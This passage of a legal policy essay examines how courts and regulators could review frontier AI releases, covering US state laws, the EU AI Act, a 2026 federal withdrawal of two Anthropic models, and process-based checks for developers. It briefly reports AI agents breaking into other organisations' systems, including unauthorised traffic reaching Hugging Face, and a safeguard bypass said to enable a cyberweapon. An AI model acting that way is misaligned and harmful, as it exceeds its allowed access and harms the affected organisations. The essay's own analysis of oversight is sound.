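The multiplier also affects how long the firm must keep testing. Suppose each further three months of testing costs $1bn and halves the remaining risk. With a multiplier of 3, the firm would test for nine months and release at a risk of 1 in 4,000. With a multiplier of 10, it would test for fifteen months and release at a risk of 1 in 16,000, and the last $1bn of testing would prevent only $125m of expected harm.

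That looks wasteful, but there are reasons to accept some waste. The firm estimates the risk itself and profits if the estimate is low. If it understates the risk by a factor of three, a multiplier of 3 corrects the error exactly. The people at risk also haven't agreed to it and won't be fully compensated. But ignoring users' losses makes sense for a mine or a chemical plant, where the operator bears most of the cost of a precaution, and much less sense for a model that might help doctors find tumours. A law for AI should count users' losses as well as the firm's costs.

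Under this rule, the firm would have to wait even with a record that would pass arbitrariness review. In that record, a rival's model cuts the savings from testing to $1bn. With a multiplier of 3, that counts as $3bn, which is more than the $2bn that delay costs the firm and its users.

### Can anyone weigh these things?

Lives, money and medical progress have no common unit. In a 1988 trade case, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court objected to a balancing test by comparing it to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. But governments make such comparisons whenever they decide which dangerous roads to rebuild, and British officials value a prevented death at a little over £2m to keep the comparisons consistent. Courts can also decide many cases without weighing anything. The Bavarian pharmacist won because the state had milder options, and an AI firm that left out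 a cheap, effective filter would lose for the same reason. A judge would have to make the comparison if one model could both find tumours and help attackers, but judges have no special skill at that, so the legislature should choose the multiplier.

Critics also say that the test lets judges reach whatever result they like. *Bank Mellat* gives them some support, since nine judges used much the same test and split five to four. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought there were no rational standards for weighing rights against each other. The legal theorist Robert Alexy answered with a formula. In a simplified version, the judge scores the damage to each side as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), then multiplies each score by 1, 1/2 or 1/4 according to how well the evidence supports the claimed damage.

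In the invented release, the harm to outsiders is serious but the evidence for it is weak, so their score is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The harm to the firm from delay is light but nearly certain, so its score is 1 × 1 = 1. Alexy would leave a tie to the decision-maker. If the judge thought the evidence of danger only slightly better, the outsiders' score would be 4 × 1/2 = 2 and the firm would have to wait. The formula makes it easy to see where two judges disagree. But a scale that stops at 4 gives one death the same score as 500,000, so the British multipliers, though rough, are better for catastrophes.

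Uncertainty about the risk is the harder problem. If competent estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who uses a multiplier of 10 and counts only the firm's costs doesn't have to choose between them, because the firm must wait under any of them. But if some competent people put the risk at 1 in 1 million, the result would depend on the burden of proof. A firm that had to disprove every imaginable disaster could never release anything.

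Courts have put limits on this. Under *Pfizer*, purely hypothetical risks do not count. In 2008 the Court of Appeal in London quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil died after jumping from playground steps, because safety law is concerned with real risks rather than the ordinary ones of daily life. A law for AI could also require evidence that a firm's safeguards withstood skilled attackers, rather than proof that nobody will ever misuse its model.

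## How far do regulators defer to AI firms today?

No government has published figures for how much risk from an AI model is tolerable, as Britain's safety regulator has for industrial sites, so somebody has to judge whether each model's risk is acceptable. California and New York leave that judgment to the developer. The European Union lets the developer judge first, but the European Commission can overrule it. Since June 2026, US federal officials have restricted two companies' new models under rules they haven't published.

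### California and New York

California nearly adopted a much stricter law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100m to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500m of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. A developer whose violation did harm or created an imminent threat could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of its spending on computing power for training.

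Under that bill, a judge would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, which is merits review. The invented firm would probably have lost, as it would under the Hand formula. But the judge would also have considered the quality of the firm's safety protocol, how faithfully the firm had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. None of these factors was conclusive, so a careful process would have helped the firm but not guaranteed a win.

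Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. That objection was about which models the law should cover, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't limit how much risk a developer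 may accept in its framework.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. If the invented firm's framework had promised three more months of testing and the firm then skipped them, it would save $1bn and owe perhaps a few million dollars. It could also rewrite the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Directors who knowingly broke the promise would probably worry more about a shareholder suit than about the penalty.

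New York took the same path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1bn of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53. The new provisions dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10m to $1m. The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

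Dropping "unreasonable risk" from these statutes mostly removed the state's power to apply that standard before harm occurs. Developers can fairly call the standard vague, but negligence law already holds them to it afterward.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't define how much risk may remain.

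The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that fills part of the gap in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. A developer that signs the safety chapter defines its own risk tiers based on what a model can do, explains why it would consider a given level of risk acceptable, and leaves a margin for error. It promises to develop, release or use a model only if the risks meet those criteria.

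The developer must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify in detail the decision to go ahead, describe conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how the developer made the decision. Such a report comes close to the record that arbitrariness review would require. The developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report before release, but the office can act on what it reads.

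Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. If the invented firm had a turnover of $20bn, the largest fine would be $600m, less than the $1bn it saves by releasing early. The threat of losing the European market is more serious. If its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require new safeguards, and it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly mentioned recalls on September 11 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents.

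So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. In October the Commission confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

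*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI was still testing the model that broke into Hugging Face and, as Huxiu notes, did not intend to release it. Companies that signed the code have promised to manage risks during development too, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the narrow reading is right, the invented firm could use its model internally for months before the EU had any say. Californian law would at least require it to assess the risks of that use and send the state regular summaries.

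### Washington

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies must build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. Developers of such models can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

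Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable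 models. It lifted the order on July 1 without any court having examined either account. CEPA, a foreign-policy research group, argues that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems against attack.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request rather than under an order. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities the government had vetted. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration, but its description of the effect is fair, since OpenAI was deciding how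 to respond two weeks after its main rival's models became unavailable.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. The hypothetical firm therefore couldn't find out whether a 1 in 500 risk was acceptable, or even whether officials think in those terms.

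The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a published standard that is surprisingly close to merits review. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An agency applying this test to a release would weigh the harm against the benefits itself. However, a 1 in 500 risk would be hard to call "likely", which is also a problem for a plaintiff seeking an injunction.

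| Rules | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | What happens to the invented release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as first passed | A court, if the attorney general sues | The court could find the risk unreasonable |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as enacted | The firm | It is lawful if the firm's own framework allows it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The firm, unless the Commission steps in | It goes ahead, but the Commission may later demand safeguards or a recall |
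| Federal order and export controls | Officials, by request or by letter | The firm can't tell in advance |

### What a court would ask of a regulator

A firm that a regulator overrules can go to court, and the judge then has to decide how far to defer to the regulator.

American judges will first ask which statute allowed the regulator to act. They interpret statutes themselves, and the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorised. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the federal government has even less room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

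The Commerce Department relied on export law, which covers the "release" of controlled technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. In its letter, Commerce also cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned.

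Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued over the order on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company could lose even if its reading of the law is better. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges can't consider whether an order was arbitrary. They can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had no power to act. But in 2022, in a case about a Chinese textile company, a federal appeals court held that a claim that officials had no power to act succeeds only if their error was extreme and obvious.

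The exemption also lets Commerce act without giving public reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such private letters to control chip sales to China, but had never used them so broadly. Under most other laws, a regulator would have to give reasons that could survive arbitrariness review.

Officials can avoid judicial review by asking firms to do something instead of ordering them to. Courts generally review only final decisions, and a firm that agrees to a request leaves no such decision to review. Requests that restrict speech are a partial exception. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had merely advised distributors which books it found objectionable, because the advice came with the threat of prosecution.

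Fair procedure normally means telling a firm the evidence against it and letting it respond before the decision takes effect. National security can delay this but shouldn't remove it. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to sell wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court declined to question his judgment of the danger, but held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI firm could cite the ruling to ask for the report of the test that led officials to block its model. In the EU, the Commission must hear a company before ordering it to withdraw a model, and must give reasons for the order. Judges would probably defer to the Commission's technical findings, though, as they did in the Pfizer case.

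If a model or its weights count as speech, a licensing system faces stricter limits. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because it lacked three safeguards: a short deadline for the censor to approve a film or go to court, a requirement that the censor prove the film unlawful, and a prompt court ruling. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied these requirements to export controls on a mathematician's encryption program and found the controls unlawful. But the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question stayed open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections anyway. Deadlines and a burden of proof on the regulator would also protect a firm whose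 model isn't speech.

### How far national security lowers the bar

In a separate dispute, two courts reached opposite results on much the same facts within a month. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each declaration separately.

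Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic against the government on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that judges owe the government deference on national security, but it examines whether officials believed their own reasons. Judge Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Officials' only justification for their three actions against Anthropic was a four-page memo, written after two of them. The memo relied largely on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models once the military was using them, which the government later backed away from. A few days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for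 its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, exceeded its statutory authority and acted arbitrarily.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority called for "more deference" on questions of national security. The outcome differed partly because the majority read the second statute to cover any company that can limit how its product works, whatever its motives. The judges also reached a different conclusion about why the Pentagon had acted, finding that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

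The majority also excused Hegseth from steps that an ordinary agency might have to take. He had not given Anthropic advance notice, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the judges thought any error harmless because the company had since objected without success. He also did not have to look for a narrower measure, as a proportionality test would require, and could make "a clean break" without studying each use of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deliberate subversion, not open enforcement of a contract.

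On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

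Both cases concern the government as a customer. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and the appeals court was reluctant to manage the military's purchases during a war. Neither reason would support a regulator that stopped hospitals and banks from using a model. But Justice Department lawyers also told Judge Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't assess them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument could apply to any model, so if opacity alone justified a ban, officials could ban whichever one they liked. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

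*Just Security's Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* compares the dispute with two Supreme Court rulings. In 2018 the Court upheld President Trump's travel ban despite his statements about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security purpose. In 2019 it rejected a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official reason was contrived. A judge could reconcile the rulings by accepting officials' predictions about a danger while still asking whether they acted on those predictions. In AI cases, the judge would defer to government testers who conclude that a model helps attackers, but would closely examine an order issued without any testing to support it.

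### Too much deference, or too few rules

Critics of the state laws and the EU's early enforcement say regulators trust developers too much. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's break-ins that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and a clearer view of internal deployment. Civil society groups are pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

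Critics of Washington object that officials intervene without rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" in which officials acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold. The free-market R Street Institute points out that all software has flaws, so a government that can withdraw a model whenever someone finds a flaw can withdraw any model. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He agrees with her that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review.

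Both complaints can be true because they concern different powers. California can see a developer's reasons but can't reject them, while Commerce stopped a release without having to publish its reasons. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, would keep testing voluntary because it expects any licensing power to become a political tool for whoever holds it. That is a serious worry, but the June order shows that officials can already use older laws in this way, with fewer limits than a licensing statute would probably contain.

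A proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, would have Congress create a review agency. The agency could restrict a model only after an independently validated finding and a written decision, it would bear the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. This would answer most of the complaints about the Commerce letter. But an agency that had to prove a danger could fail because it hadn't seen the developer's test results. It would need the AI Office's power to demand documents and run its own tests, and its deadlines would need to pause while a developer withheld documents.

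## What can a reviewer check without deciding whether the release was right?

A judge who has never read a safety evaluation can still find out when a company wrote its risk assessment, who had the power to stop the release, and what happened to the people who objected. American courts already ask similar questions about boards and agencies. No law yet makes an AI developer answer all of them, but a legislature that wanted process-based review could require these eight checks:

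| Check | Evidence to ask for | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A record made before the decision | Dated files naming who supplied evidence, who objected and who decided | Files that the firm wrote after the approval, or after a complaint |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Every version of the safety framework, set beside the dates of the test results | A threshold that moved after the model crossed it |
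| Tests by outsiders with real access | The testers' contract, and a list of what the firm refused them | Outsiders tested an earlier model, or needed permission to publish |
| A safety case | The argument, its assumptions and an expert's attempt to break it | The argument covers a narrower use than the firm approved |
| A decision-maker with no commercial stake | Pay terms, reporting lines and past decisions | The person who could say no would lose a bonus by saying it |
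| Recorded dissent, with protection for dissenters | Objections in the objectors' own words, and what became of the objectors | Nobody ever objects, or those who do leave |
| Reasons that answer the strongest objection | A written reply to the most serious critic | The firm answers a weaker point |
| Monitoring, with triggers for withdrawal | Alarm logs, response times and the date of the last shutdown test | An alarm goes off and nobody has authority to act |

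A firm can meet most of these requirements on paper without changing how it decides, so a reviewer has to know how each one can fail.

### Records and thresholds

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that a developer should record each important decision before acting on it. The record would name the person who decided and state whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would learn who had objected, so junior staff could object without suffering for it.

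A release is usually the last of many decisions, so the record has to start well before the launch meeting. Last summer's break-in at Hugging Face is an example. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May, but OpenAI didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. A reviewer would want to know what the engineers concluded in May and whom they told, and a file that began with the model's approval wouldn't include that.

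A firm should set its thresholds before it sees the results, because otherwise it can move the pass mark to fit them. Medical researchers register a trial's main measure before they see any data for the same reason. AI developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since the field moves quickly, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a change as suspicious in itself. The reviewer should ask what the firm learned between the old threshold and the new one, apart from the unfavorable result. A rule that a looser threshold applies only to the next model, unless an outside assessor agrees otherwise, would settle most cases.

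Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. They admit that these numbers don't measure safety directly, because a long review can be a bad one. It is more important to have a list, published beforehand, of the work a developer must finish before it takes the next step. If the developer starts training a new model while serious questions about the last one remain open, a reviewer can see that without understanding either model.

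### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. OpenAI's pilot began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study or test AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and is glad the pilot exists, but agrees that it isn't employee-level access.

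A reviewer should check whether the assessors saw the evidence behind the particular claim they were assessing. The assessors don't necessarily need full employee access, because every extra person who can reach a model's weights gives a thief another way to get them. The most useful document would be a list of everything the assessors asked for and didn't get. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter citing reports that OpenAI may have limited the outside audit of the break-in. If the auditors had kept such a list, a reviewer could have quickly checked whether those reports were right.

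A reviewer can also check when assessors are allowed to publish their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but if it runs past the release date, the public learns about the problem only after the model is on sale.

A reviewer can also check who pays the assessor, since an assessor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to go easy on it. In its October letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic proposed that developers pay into a state-run fund that would pay the auditors, according to Stanciuc. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a common fund, but they argue that money alone won't make an assessor a supervisor. Bank supervisors can question a bank, then warn it, then issue a legally binding order, while an AI assessor can usually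 only write a report. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let one person who doesn't report to the chief executive halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

A common fund also fails if firms can choose who inspects them. In 2007 Countrywide, then America's largest mortgage lender, switched its federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. So the body that runs the fund should assign assessors to developers and rotate them.

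### The safety case

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose a documentation scheme that starts before training. A developer would write down the capabilities it expects a model to have and what could go wrong. Outsiders would examine the model's internal workings during development. If an unexpected capability appeared, the developer would pause and assess it. Each major release would need a safety case that included any unexpected capabilities.

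Safety cases for AI borrow much from nuclear power and aviation. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal procedures while ignoring awkward facts, which researchers have called "strategic overlooking". A safety case can fail the same way, because a team that has to argue that a model is safe will look for evidence that it is. A reviewer can't judge all of the technical evidence, but can ask whether the firm paid a capable person to find flaws in the argument and gave that person enough time. The reviewer can also check whether the firm's sales contracts are consistent with the safety case's assumptions, such as that filters stay on.

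Kierans and colleagues think developers would write these documents out of self-interest, because American courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. A federal certificate could also cap the liability of firms that met the standards, as American law caps the liability of nuclear operators. The argument about reasonable care is sound. The cap would be a weaker incentive for the invented firm, which expects to pay $1bn in damages if it releases now. If the firm could earn the certificate only by spending $1bn on three more months of testing, any cap above zero would still leave testing slightly more expensive than releasing.

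### Who could have said no

Most senior people at an AI company own shares in it, so a decision-maker with no commercial stake will usually have to come from outside management. Kierans and colleagues want independent safety boards with the power to halt development. OpenAI's nonprofit parent already has a similar safety committee.

A board's formal power may not be enough to stop a release. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman. The law professor Stavros Gadinis recalls in Fortune that Microsoft and seven hundred employees reversed the decision within days. The dispute wasn't about releasing a particular model, but it suggests that investors and employees can override a board that has the legal right to say no.

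A reviewer should therefore look at how a body has used its power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read an admission that a company has never stopped anything than a description of its process. They warn against counting stops, since a careful company may fix problems before anyone has to stop a release, and prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone objected. A committee that is blamed for disasters but gains nothing from useful products will tend to refuse too much, so it should also have to give reasons for refusing.

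### What happened to the people who objected

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was conducting the outside audit.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the details.

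The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press.

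A reviewer could check much of this without knowing anything about AI:

- what Korbak sent to METR, what the audit agreement allowed him to send, and whether colleagues who sent similar material kept their jobs
- whether Wang's request to the IT department exists, and which emails she opened after making it
- whether Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, as the researchers' letter says he did
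- when the company began its investigation, what prompted it, and whether the people who ordered it were among those whose conduct METR was examining

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can punish a real breach that it would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. Under the American statute that protects whistleblowers at listed companies, employees need to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that employees don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

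California's law on frontier models uses a similar rule for safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but it covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them. It may not protect an employee who tells too much to an embedded assessor from a private auditor such as METR. Lawmakers who want assessors inside companies should extend the protection to what employees tell those assessors.

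The reviewer of a release has a narrower task than an employment judge, and needs to know whether staff would still report a danger. The three researchers say OpenAI's handling of their dismissals has made colleagues afraid to speak. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats have asked the company to protect whistleblowers. To find out whether staff are afraid, the reviewer could interview them confidentially and count the objections they raised before and after October. Even if OpenAI is right about every fact, employees who can't see those facts may keep quiet. OpenAI could show its evidence to an outsider the staff trust, who could tell them whether it holds up.

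### Answering objections and watching for trouble

The strongest objection to a release often comes from one or two people, and companies tend to summarise it in a form that is easier to answer. To prevent this, the objectors should write the objection themselves and, after the firm replies, say whether the reply addresses their point, even if they disagree with it.

After release, a firm needs to know which events would make it restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic told Newsom that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but that a law concerned only with shutdown could give false comfort. Anthropic also favours smaller steps, such as switching off one agent or cutting off one customer. A firm is more likely to use these, because it will hesitate to cut off millions of users over an ambiguous warning. A reviewer would ask when the firm last tested each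 step and how long it took. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a named owner and an expiry date, so that it stops unless someone renews it.

None of this works once a firm has published a model's weights.

### Gadinis's standard

Gadinis's "social business judgment standard" is the most developed proposal for turning checks like these into a legal test. *Beyond the Corporate Culture Wars* explains the standard by describing how some companies already write general policies, apply them in particular decisions, and monitor whether the business complies. Its main AI example is Microsoft, which has reviewed more than 900 AI applications through its process for sensitive uses and sends the hardest cases to the chief executive. Microsoft also declined to supply facial recognition for police body cameras.

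Under his proposal, courts would check whether a board had such a system but still defer to its final decision. He points to two precedents. In the 1980s companies began buying fairness opinions, in which a bank says that the price of a deal is fair, and in the 1990s they adopted independent audit committees. Courts came to treat both as signs of a careful board.

Fairness opinions are a slightly awkward precedent. The company chooses and pays the bank, which often earns most of its fee only if the deal goes through. Boards soon learned that they could buy an opinion for almost any deal, so having one is weak evidence that the price is fair. AI safety assessments could become equally uninformative unless someone other than the firm chooses and pays the assessors.

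Gadinis's test also applies to a company's system rather than to a single release, so a developer with excellent policies could pass it while rushing out one dangerous model. And it leaves open how closely a court should examine the decision when a company fails the test. Delaware's law on controlling shareholders sets a clear standard for that.

### Earning a lighter review

When a controlling shareholder buys out the other shareholders, it is on both sides of the deal, so Delaware courts traditionally made it prove that the deal was entirely fair. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), known as MFW, the Delaware Supreme Court let controllers qualify for the deferential business judgment rule instead. Ronald Perelman's holding company, which owned about 43% of M&F Worldwide, offered to buy the rest and said at the outset that it would go ahead only if an independent committee and a majority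 of the other shareholders both approved. Both approved a price of $25 a share, and the court declined to examine it.

The MFW conditions translate fairly well to a release:

| Condition for the controller's deal | Counterpart for an AI release |
|---|---|
| The controller accepts the protections before any bargaining over price | The firm accepts the checks before it sees the model's test results |
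| The committee is independent, picks its own advisers and can refuse | People with no commercial stake can commission tests and refuse the release |
| The committee takes care to negotiate a fair price | They examine the safety case and the strongest objection to it |
| A majority of the other shareholders approves, with full information and no coercion | An outside body with full access approves on behalf of the people at risk |

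If a firm met the conditions, the court would check only whether its process was genuine. Otherwise, the firm would have to prove that releasing the model was at least as good as the alternatives, taking everyone's losses into account.

The comparison is weakest in its last row. Perelman's fellow shareholders could vote on the deal themselves, and they would be paid if they agreed. Billions of people who might suffer from a cyberattack can't vote on a release, so someone has to stand in for them, perhaps a regulator or assessors who answer to the common fund. Any stand-in will be less reliable than people voting on their own money, which is a reason to give a firm somewhat less deference than Delaware courts give a controller.

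In March 2025, after several large companies had left Delaware or threatened to, its legislature loosened its conditions for deference. For most deals with a controller, either the committee or the shareholder vote is now enough, and the controller no longer has to promise the vote at the beginning. The law also presumes that directors of listed companies are independent if the board finds that they meet stock exchange rules. The legislature kept both requirements for deals that take a company private, where shareholders lose their stake for good. AI developers can threaten to move too, so a single state that set strict conditions would probably face the same pressure.

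### Stricter conditions for worse harms

Reserving the double requirement for the deals that are hardest to undo is worth copying. The conditions could depend on whether the firm could withdraw a model and how much harm it might do. The dividing line would be New York's definition of critical harm, which is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn of damage.

| Possible harm | The firm can withdraw the model | The firm can't withdraw it |
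|---|---|---|
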